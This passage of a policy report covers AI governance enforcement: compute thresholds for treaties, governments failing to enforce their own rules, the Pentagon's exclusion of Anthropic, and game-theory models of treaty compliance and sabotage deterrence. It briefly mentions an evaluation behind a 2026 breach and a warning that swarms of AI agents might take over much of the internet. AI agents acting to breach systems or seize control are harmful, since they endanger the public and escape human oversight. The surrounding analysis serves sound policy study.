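Legislators can lower the computing threshold. AB 1 would cut California's threshold tenfold, making up for about two years of progress at the threefold rate. For treaties, lower limits mean many more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The four detailed treaty proposals they compare would forbid training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so some would be far harder to verify than others.

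*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if the trend continued until someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot keep a given capability from spreading forever. They see its purpose as monitoring the most advanced AI, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production or research into more efficient training, but this would considerably hinder useful work.

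### What chip counts leave out

Developers are getting better at splitting a training run among distant sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with about 5,000 chips each might together complete a run that none could manage alone. A verifier would therefore have to monitor smaller sites and add up the computation they do. Tracking chips from the factory would still help, as would whistleblowers, because a dispersed project may need more people who could report it.

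Developers also improve models after the initial training by training them further on particular tasks and letting them reason for longer before answering. One of the treaty proposals sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for changes to an existing model. SB 53 counts later training towards its threshold, but not the compute a company uses to run the finished model, so a model can become more capable in use without moving closer to the threshold.

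Many safety rules have little to do with how much compute a company uses. Perfect accounting of compute could have confirmed that OpenAI ran the evaluation behind the July 2026 breach, but it would not have revealed the insecure network or the dismissed alert. Counting chips also cannot show whether a company protects its weights from theft, reports incidents or lets its safety team delay a release. Checking these things requires auditing the company's conduct.

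## Holding governments to their own AI rules

Audits, fines and chip counts work only if the government in charge uses them. It can ignore, postpone or repeal its rules, or underfund the agency that enforces them. Governments also buy and use AI, so they have their own rules to follow.

A government can break a rule on its own use of AI or fail to enforce a rule against companies, and these failures call for different remedies. Judges often cancel an unlawful government decision, but they rarely order officials to pursue a particular company.

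### Rules that lapse, wait or go unenforced

America's security rules for chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew them. Since 2007 the Department of Homeland Security had required high-risk sites, about 3,200 of them by the end, to protect dangerous chemicals from theft and attack. Congress had given the programme an expiry date and renewed it several times. That July the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew it again, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme's legal authority ended on the 28th.

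Inspectors could then enter a plant only if its owner agreed. They had been making about 160 inspections a month and had found at least one security gap in more than a third of them. Two years later, Congress had still not renewed the programme. At the old rate, inspectors had missed about 3,800 inspections by then and would have found a gap in roughly 1,300 of them.

A government can also leave a law in force and decline to apply it. In 2024 Congress voted to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the ban began in January 2025. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban for 75 days, then kept extending that instruction until a deal closed a year later.

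Many EU member states missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming the national authorities that would enforce many of its rules. Germany's government did not approve a bill naming its main regulator until February 2026. That same month, the European Commission missed a deadline to publish guidance on which uses of AI count as high-risk, a category that includes screening job applicants.

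The EU then postponed the high-risk rules. Most will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as toys will apply from August 2028. The delay had a practical justification, since companies were still waiting for technical standards explaining how to comply. But the authorities were partly to blame for the lack of readiness, and companies that had prepared on time gained nothing from the delay. The EU did not postpone the duties for frontier models, which the AI Office enforces itself.

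### What auditors found in government

American agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020. Congress later required the lists by law, but for only five years. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 had given complete information about each use. The GAO also found that one of the two cybersecurity uses the Department of Homeland Security had listed was not AI.

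Agencies did no better at assessing risk. A 2023 order from President Biden required them to assess the dangers of AI in 16 sectors, including energy and water. The GAO found in December 2024 that they had submitted the assessments, but that none measured both how much harm an AI failure could do and how likely it was. President Trump revoked the order a month later.

The White House has also moved its own deadlines. In March 2024 it gave agencies until that December to test and monitor AI that affects people's safety or rights, or stop using it, although agencies could ask for up to another year. A new administration replaced the policy in April 2025 and gave agencies a further year to apply similar checks to "high-impact" AI. Meanwhile, the number of uses of generative AI at 11 agencies the GAO studied rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

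British government departments must publish a record of each algorithm that plays a significant part in decisions about the public. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the official website in January 2025.

If an agency leaves an AI system out of its inventory, outsiders who have never heard of the system can't ask whether it was tested. Some of the riskiest uses are outside these rules. The Pentagon does not have to publish an inventory of its individual uses, and the EU AI Act does not cover systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

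### What can compel a government to act

| Remedy | What it can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Cancel an unlawful decision, or order a specific step that the law requires | Judges usually leave it to officials to choose which companies to pursue |
| Statutory deadlines | Give a court a date against which to judge delay | Legislators can move the date |
| Citizen suits | Let people outside government bring the case | Many AI laws, including SB 53, do not provide for them |
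| Legislatures | Withhold money, demand documents and question officials | The majority may support the government |
| Audit offices | Obtain records and publish failures | Agencies can reject their recommendations |
| Inspectors general | Investigate an agency from inside | The president can dismiss many of them |
| Independent agencies | Apply rules without asking ministers or the president | They depend on others for appointments and money |
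| EU infringement proceedings | Make a member state pay until it complies | A fine usually takes two court judgments |

Courts are most useful when the law requires one definite act. In 1990 Congress told the new Chemical Safety Board to make companies report accidental chemical releases, but set no deadline. The board had still not written the rule in 2017, when environmental groups sued. In February 2019 a judge gave the board 12 months, and it issued the rule a year later. A deadline would have made an earlier lawsuit simpler. EU law required the European Commission to define hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. Sweden sued after the Commission missed that deadline, and won in 2015.

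Decisions about whom to prosecute are much harder to challenge. In 1985 the Supreme Court rejected a case from death row prisoners who wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in lethal injections. It held that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

SB 53 contains duties of both kinds. A court could probably order California's Office of Emergency Services to publish its first summary of incident reports if the office failed to do so in 2027, but no one could do much if the Attorney General decided not to sue OpenAI over the missing risk tiers.

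People harmed by the government's own use of AI can often go to court themselves. In 2020, in a case brought by Cardiff resident Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force had not adequately assessed the privacy risks or done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It revised its procedures and later resumed using the technology. Bridges could sue because cameras had scanned a crowd he was in, but someone whose benefits claim is rejected by an unlisted algorithm may never learn that there is anything to challenge.

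Audit offices and inspectors general can discover such systems but can't switch them off. The GAO can't compel agencies to follow its recommendations, but by its own count they carry out roughly three quarters of them within four years. Inspectors general are more vulnerable to dismissal. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

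Legal independence may not protect a regulator either. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose commissioners serve fixed terms so that presidents cannot easily direct them. Industry fees like those in New York's RAISE Act protect an agency's budget more than they protect its leaders from dismissal.

The EU can impose large fines on member governments and collect them even if a government refuses to pay. In December 2020, its Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU asylum law. Hungary did not comply, and in June 2024 the court ordered it to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of non-compliance. When Hungary refused to pay, the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. The Commission could use the same procedure against a country that still had no AI authority, but this could take years, as three and a half years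 passed between the two Hungarian judgments.

### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

Governments can reward safe conduct through their purchasing, but they may want fewer restrictions than a developer thinks safe. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms allowed the military to use Anthropic's model, Claude, to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

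In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its usage restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

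Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with a military operation. A memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to accept the new term and its ability to change Claude's behaviour. It also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation. The operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to media reports that Anthropic gave the court (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer,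 2026) defended the Pentagon's concern about a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic answered that its restrictions existed only in the contract. It could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter or shut down Claude once it was on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before using it. Anthropic also said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

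### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts because Congress assigned cases under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence purchasing law | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
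| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data and other manipulation |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedure | The errors were serious | Any error was harmless |
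| Outcome | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The two courts did not contradict each other on what the statutes mean. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. It read the 2018 law as covering manipulation even without a bad motive, so it considered Anthropic's conduct regardless of the company's reasons. The judges accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude through training. The Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and each would give the company another chance to build in limits.

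The rulings do conflict over why the government acted. Lin relied partly on timing. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the designation, and on 4 March, the day after the designation became formal, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also noted that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and now cited possible sabotage of future versions and a lack of trust.

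The D.C. Circuit's explanation plausibly accounts for the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude, which came just after the refusal. It does not account for the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised that ban. At an earlier hearing, its lawyers had said that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

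The case also tested whether the Pentagon had followed rules meant to restrain it. The defence purchasing law requires the secretary to determine that milder measures would not be enough and explain why to Congress, but Lin found only boilerplate statements. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The D.C. Circuit was more forgiving about procedure under the statute it was reviewing, because Anthropic later received the supporting documents and had a chance to respond.

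Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and being treated as a security threat.

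CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turned a defence against foreign espionage into a possible means of coercing suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court, but its concern follows from the majority's own definition of manipulation. If motive is irrelevant, many ordinary licence restrictions could count as manipulation.

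The exclusion has remained in force throughout. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April, calling the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk" compared with interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

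Lin's ruling was still in effect in late September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. While both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems but cannot rely on the wider bans.

### A buyer's power over a safety policy

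Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere. Losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if all had taken effect, would have cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even if the loss had been only $2 billion, refusing the new term would have cost Anthropic about 20 times as much that year as losing the agreement. Few developers could keep a safety policy at that price, and rivals that saw the dispute might never adopt one.

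The dispute also shows that when a government can choose among several developers, one developer's refusal restrains it only if the others refuse too. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban.

A government's promise to use AI lawfully protects the public only as well as the law does. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. The government has a fair argument that elected leaders, not company executives, should decide how an army fights. Congress could settle the matter by setting limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance that bind the Pentagon whichever AI model it buys.

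### One national rule or many

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, would remove one check on a federal government that doesn't enforce its own rules. Congress can write a federal standard as a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or as a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

If the draft Great American AI Act took effect in mid-2027, its three-year block on state laws about AI development would last until mid-2030. The block could prevent Illinois's first two or three rounds of annual audits, which are due to begin in 2028.

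Earlier attempts to block state AI laws failed or fell short. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order could not cancel those laws because only Congress or a court can do that.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that a model developed in California is sold everywhere, so one state's legislators govern people who cannot vote for them. Developers would have one set of deadlines and definitions instead of several. A federal agency could see classified intelligence about weapons and attackers and gather scarce experts in one place. The argument about expertise is the strongest. The cost of complying with several similar laws is a serious problem for a small software company, but much less of one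 for a frontier developer with billions in revenue.

States reply that they have passed frontier safety laws while Congress has not. They can also enforce rules alongside the federal government. California could test Volkswagen's repaired cars because it has its own authority over car emissions. In AI, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

Suppose a federal regulator would catch and penalise 40% of breaches, and a state would independently catch 30%. Together they would catch 58%, because 42% of breaches would escape both (0.6 × 0.7). If preemption ended state enforcement, the federal regulator would have to raise its rate from 40% to 58% to maintain the same deterrence. In practice, the gain from a second enforcer is probably smaller, since both would often rely on the same reports and whistleblowers.

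A second enforcer is most valuable when the first has a reason not to act. The federal government buys AI from the developers it would regulate, and it punished one of them, Anthropic, for the restrictions it placed on its AI. States also have conflicts of interest (California, for example, uses Claude), but they are unlikely to have the same conflict as the federal government at the same time.

Congress could reduce the risk by making preemption conditional. Federal law would override state laws only once the draft's federally licensed verifiers were operating, and the state laws would take effect again if the verifiers lost their funding or legal authority. Without such a condition, a lapse like the one in chemical security could leave frontier developers with no federal inspector while states were still barred from sending their own.

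## Enforcing agreements between countries

No international authority can force a country to keep a treaty the way a national court can force a company to obey the law. The International Court of Justice in The Hague can hear a dispute only if both countries have accepted its authority. It relies on the UN Security Council to enforce its judgments, and five countries, including the United States and China, can veto the Council's resolutions. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

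Most arms control treaties also let members withdraw after a few months' notice. The United States left its missile defence treaty with Russia this way in 2002. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by keeping it than by breaking it, given how the others would respond.

### When restraint pays

Suppose two countries agree to limit AI training, and every three months each secretly decides whether to keep to the limit. The numbers measure how much each country values the result.

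| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3 each | A: 0, B: 5 |
| A cheats | A: 5, B: 0 | 1 each |

If the countries faced this choice only once, both would cheat, because each would do better by cheating, whatever the other did. Each would get 1 when it could have had 3. When they face the choice repeatedly, each can threaten to abandon the limit if it discovers that the other has cheated.

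Let δ be the weight a country places on the next period, so that a payoff of 1 three months from now is worth δ today. A country that keeps the limit forever gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

If discovery takes *k* periods, a cheat gets 5 in each of them and 1 in every later period, which is worth

[5(1 − δ*ᵏ*) + δ*ᵏ*] / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ*ᵏ*, or

δ*ᵏ* ≥ ½

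A country that cheats gains 2 per period until it is discovered and loses 2 per period afterwards. A country therefore keeps to the limit only if it cares about the time after discovery at least as much as the time before.

| Time until discovery | Minimum weight on the next period |
|---|---|
| 1 period (3 months) | 0.50 |
| 2 periods (6 months) | 0.71 |
| 4 periods (1 year) | 0.84 |
| 8 periods (2 years) | 0.92 |

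A government that gives each three-month period 0.8 times the weight of the one before would keep the agreement if inspectors needed nine months to catch a violation (0.8³ is 0.51), but not if they needed a year (0.8⁴ is 0.41). Faster verification can therefore make an agreement hold even if governments become no more patient or trusting. It matters most when leaders believe the race will end soon, because they then place little weight on later periods.

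### What the game leaves out

The model assumes that a cheat loses its advantage once the other country responds. In AI, a secret training run could produce a model that helps to build its successors, and the cheat would keep that model after discovery. If its lead is worth enough to give it *w* per period instead of 1, the condition becomes

δ*ᵏ* ≥ 2 / (5 − *w*)

When *w* is 2, a country whose cheating would be discovered after one period needs a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.5. When *w* is 3 or more, the agreement fails at any realistic weight, because a country that cheats does at least as well after discovery as it would have done by complying.

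Inspectors need to discover a forbidden training run before it finishes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, similarly bases its detection deadlines on how quickly a country could turn missing material into a weapon. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need much more processing. If forbidden training runs take three months, annual inspections would come too late to stop most of them.

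Retaliation also hurts the country that retaliates. Each country gets a payoff of 1 after the agreement collapses but 3 if they restore it, so the victim has a reason to forgive the country that cheated. The threat of retaliation deters a country less if it expects to be forgiven.

Inspectors can also raise false alarms. If there were a 2% chance each quarter that a false alarm would end the agreement, the agreement would have about a one in three chance of collapsing within five years, even if nobody cheated. A treaty needs some way to investigate an alarm before anyone retaliates, although the investigation gives a country that is cheating more time before others respond.

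### Whether countries break treaties on purpose

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments rarely cheat on treaties deliberately, because they negotiate them at length and usually join only those that suit them. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous text, a lack of money or skill to comply, or changes that take longer than the treaty allows. They thought sanctions do little about these problems, and instead recommended openness about what each country is doing, procedures for settling disputes over meaning, and technical and financial help.

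Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted in their reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), that countries usually comply with treaties and rarely punish one another. But they thought this was because most treaties, like a motorway speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour, require little change from what members would have done anyway.

The repeated game shows their point. If cheating pays *T* instead of 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, restraint holds when

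δ*ᵏ* ≥ (*T* − 3) / (*T* − 1)

If cheating is discovered after a year, a country under a shallow treaty, where the reward for cheating is 3.2, must give future payoffs a weight of at least 0.55 to have reason to comply. If a more demanding treaty raises the reward to 9, the required weight rises to 0.93. A record of good behaviour under shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that countries would obey a demanding one without stronger enforcement.

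Later research on monetary rules shows how hard it is to settle the dispute with data. Members of the International Monetary Fund can formally commit not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Simmons (2000) found that countries that had made this commitment were less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005) found that much of this difference was due to the kinds of countries that chose to commit, which suggests that the commitment itself had less effect than it seemed to.

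The best remedy for noncompliance with an AI agreement probably depends on the country. A small state that hosts foreign data centres may not know what runs inside them, and would benefit from training and equipment. The United States and China have the expertise to comply with a limit, but also strong reasons to evade it. Help would do little to weaken those reasons, though clear definitions would make it harder for either country to pass off a violation as a misunderstanding.

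### Three treaty regimes

| | What inspectors or officials check | Who decides on a breach | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Declared nuclear material and, in countries that accept an extra protocol, signs of undeclared work | The IAEA's 35-member board | A report to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Destruction of declared weapons, and chemical factories | A 41-member council and the conference of all members | Loss of voting rights, joint measures by members, referral to the UN |
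| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Each country's annual figures for production, imports and exports | The meeting of all members, advised by a ten-member committee | Help, warnings, then loss of treaty rights, including trade |

Iraq passed its nuclear inspections throughout the 1980s while secretly trying to build a bomb. Inspectors checked only the sites and material that Iraq had declared, and some of the secret work took place in other buildings at a complex they visited regularly. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

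Inspectors quickly found evidence that North Korea was violating its nuclear commitments, but other countries were slow to penalise it. Inspections began in 1992, and within months laboratory analysis indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA's board declared a breach in April 1993, but the Security Council only called on North Korea to comply. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme in return for fuel and a promise of new reactors, but it broke down in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after this test, more than 13 years after the board declared the breach. In the repeated game, *k* should therefore cover the time until other countries respond, which can be much longer than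 the time until discovery.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed them all by June 2014. But investigators from the UN and the convention's own organisation later concluded that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine in spring 2014 and used sarin in 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate in the UN Security Council. The convention's members then gave their own organisation the power to name those responsible, which did not require the Council's approval. In 2021 they imposed a small penalty on Syria by suspending its voting rights.

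The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was much more successful. It required countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members could not trade these chemicals with non-members, which made joining more attractive as membership grew. A fund created in 1990 paid developing countries for the extra cost of switching, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Every UN member state now belongs to the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered.

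The Montreal Protocol combined help with pressure. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline to stop making CFCs. Other members restricted its exports and tied financial aid to a timetable, and Russia closed its last CFC factories in 2000. Both sides of the scholarly dispute can cite this case, because Russia was short of money and the aid came with conditions.

An AI treaty would be harder to enforce than the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Companies had affordable substitutes for most CFCs soon after 1987, so the protocol cost less than governments had feared. Scientists could also detect violations by sampling the air, which would not reveal a forbidden AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of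 the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

### An international AI agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency with three tasks: setting safety standards, inspecting developers and data centres, and helping member countries benefit from AI. The third task matters because countries accept nuclear inspections partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The agency could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. The IAEA also started small, and its safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

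Critics have objected that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on nuclear weapons, that software is harder to control than uranium, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that shared tests of AI models would produce evidence about the danger, that training depends on scarce equipment, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. He accepts that the argument about equipment would weaken if developers learned to train powerful models with far less computing power, and algorithmic progress has been reducing the amount needed.

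A more serious problem, as North Korea's case suggests, is that an inspection agency can report a breach but relies on other governments to punish it. If the agency sent its findings to the Security Council, the United States and China, whose developers matter most, could each veto any action against itself. Each government could still respond to the agency's reports on its own, but only if both trusted its inspectors. Dunya News' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported in 2025 that China had promoted a global AI body of its own, so the two countries might not even support the same agency.

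Belfield contrasts his plan with a proposal by Trager and colleagues (2023) for a body that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. Aviation offers an example of how other governments could enforce such certificates. In 2021 the United States found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international standards and barred Mexican airlines from starting new routes to American cities. It did not need a vote by any international court or council to do this. Mexico changed its laws and regained its rating in 2023.

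### Chips as the reward for joining

Belfield proposes backing the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, which would allow only countries with certified AI regulation to import advanced chips. A chip register and random audits would support the agreement.

In the repeated game, suppose access to chips is worth an extra 2 per period and ends when the other countries discover cheating. If discovery takes a year, this reward lowers the weight needed for restraint from 0.84 to 0.76. For a country that can make most of its own chips and values access at only 0.2, the required weight falls only to 0.83.

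The main objection to using chips to win China's compliance is that China may come to need foreign chips less. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent thought that Chinese chips were probably many years behind, in which case access would still be worth something. But every new export restriction gives China another reason to become self-sufficient, and self-sufficiency would make a later offer of access less valuable.

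A country can also collect the reward and then break the agreement, because suppliers cannot take back chips they have already sold. Chips that need regular licence renewals would solve this problem only if China accepted them.

The United States would also have to change its policy. It restricts chip sales to stay ahead of China, so it cannot offer China the same chips as a reward for good conduct. The offer could work better with countries that want advanced AI and have no prospect of making their own chips, such as the Gulf states.

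### Trade measures against outsiders

Members of an AI agreement could restrict trade with countries that refused to join, following the example of the Montreal Protocol. They could deny outsiders cloud computing, chipmaking machines and access to their best models, or refuse to buy AI services from them. Outsiders would lose little if only a few small countries took part, but they would lose a great deal if the members included the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which together control most of the chip supply chain.

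*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. If both countries joined, few others could develop frontier AI without their chips or money, and trade measures would mainly be needed to deter smaller states from hosting developers trying to escape the rules.

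A trade ban is hard to enforce when nobody can tell how a product was made. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but the Montreal Protocol's members decided in 1993 that it was not feasible to ban goods made with CFCs that did not contain any, such as electronics cleaned with them. Most of what AI produces would also be hard to identify, because a drug or a piece of software carries no reliable sign of the model that helped design it. Members of an AI agreement could therefore block a non-member country's chatbots, but not most of the benefits that country gained from AI.

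Trade measures are also costly to use against a large economy. If China stayed outside the agreement, restrictions broad enough to change its policy would hurt its trading partners too, and China could retaliate by withholding minerals that chipmakers need. The members that suffered most would be tempted to make exceptions.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals would spy on the project and then disrupt it, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. Each country would expect this response and so would not make the attempt.

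In a repeated game, the threat of retaliation discourages countries from breaking an agreement, but retaliation may be useless once a rival has completed its model and gained an irreversible lead. Destroying the project by sabotage before then denies the rival that lead. Data centres are large, fragile and easy to damage, and countries already spy on one another's AI companies.

The strongest objection to sabotage is that a country would have to attack before it could be sure what its rival was doing. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. A country considering sabotage would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a training run was an ordinary commercial product or a bid for dominance, and how close it was to success. A mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers over a harmless model, but waiting for better evidence might leave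 the country too late to act.

Attacks can also drive a project into hiding. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the attack led Iraq to begin a larger, secret effort to build nuclear weapons, which inspectors missed for a decade. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors left. An attack on a country's data centre could similarly end the inspections that would have shown what that country was building.

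Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest ways to make threats of sabotage less dangerous, such as making clear what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities. Inspections could reduce the danger further by letting countries prove that a project is harmless. But these threats are safest when each side can see what the other is doing, and if both sides can do that, they could probably enforce an ordinary agreement too.

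### US–China talks in 2026

The United States and China began to discuss AI risks in 2026 but did not agree to any limit on development. After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, China announced a dialogue on AI, but the United States at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In July, officials were planning talks for September, which would be the first on AI under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)).

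The leaders of two American developers wanted far more. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a plan to slow AI development in three steps: independent evaluators inside companies, then coordination among democratic countries, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments if compliance can be verified. He cited the Hugging Face breach and warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

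Both governments rejected a slowdown within days. Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American debate "fear-mongering". Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's letter was an attempt to hold on to a "vanishing market lead".

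The suspicion is reasonable whatever Amodei's motives. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would stay ahead, so China would gain less from restraint than the repeated game assumes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking China's cooperation on safety. That rules out lifting the controls, which would be the most obvious way to compensate China for accepting second place.

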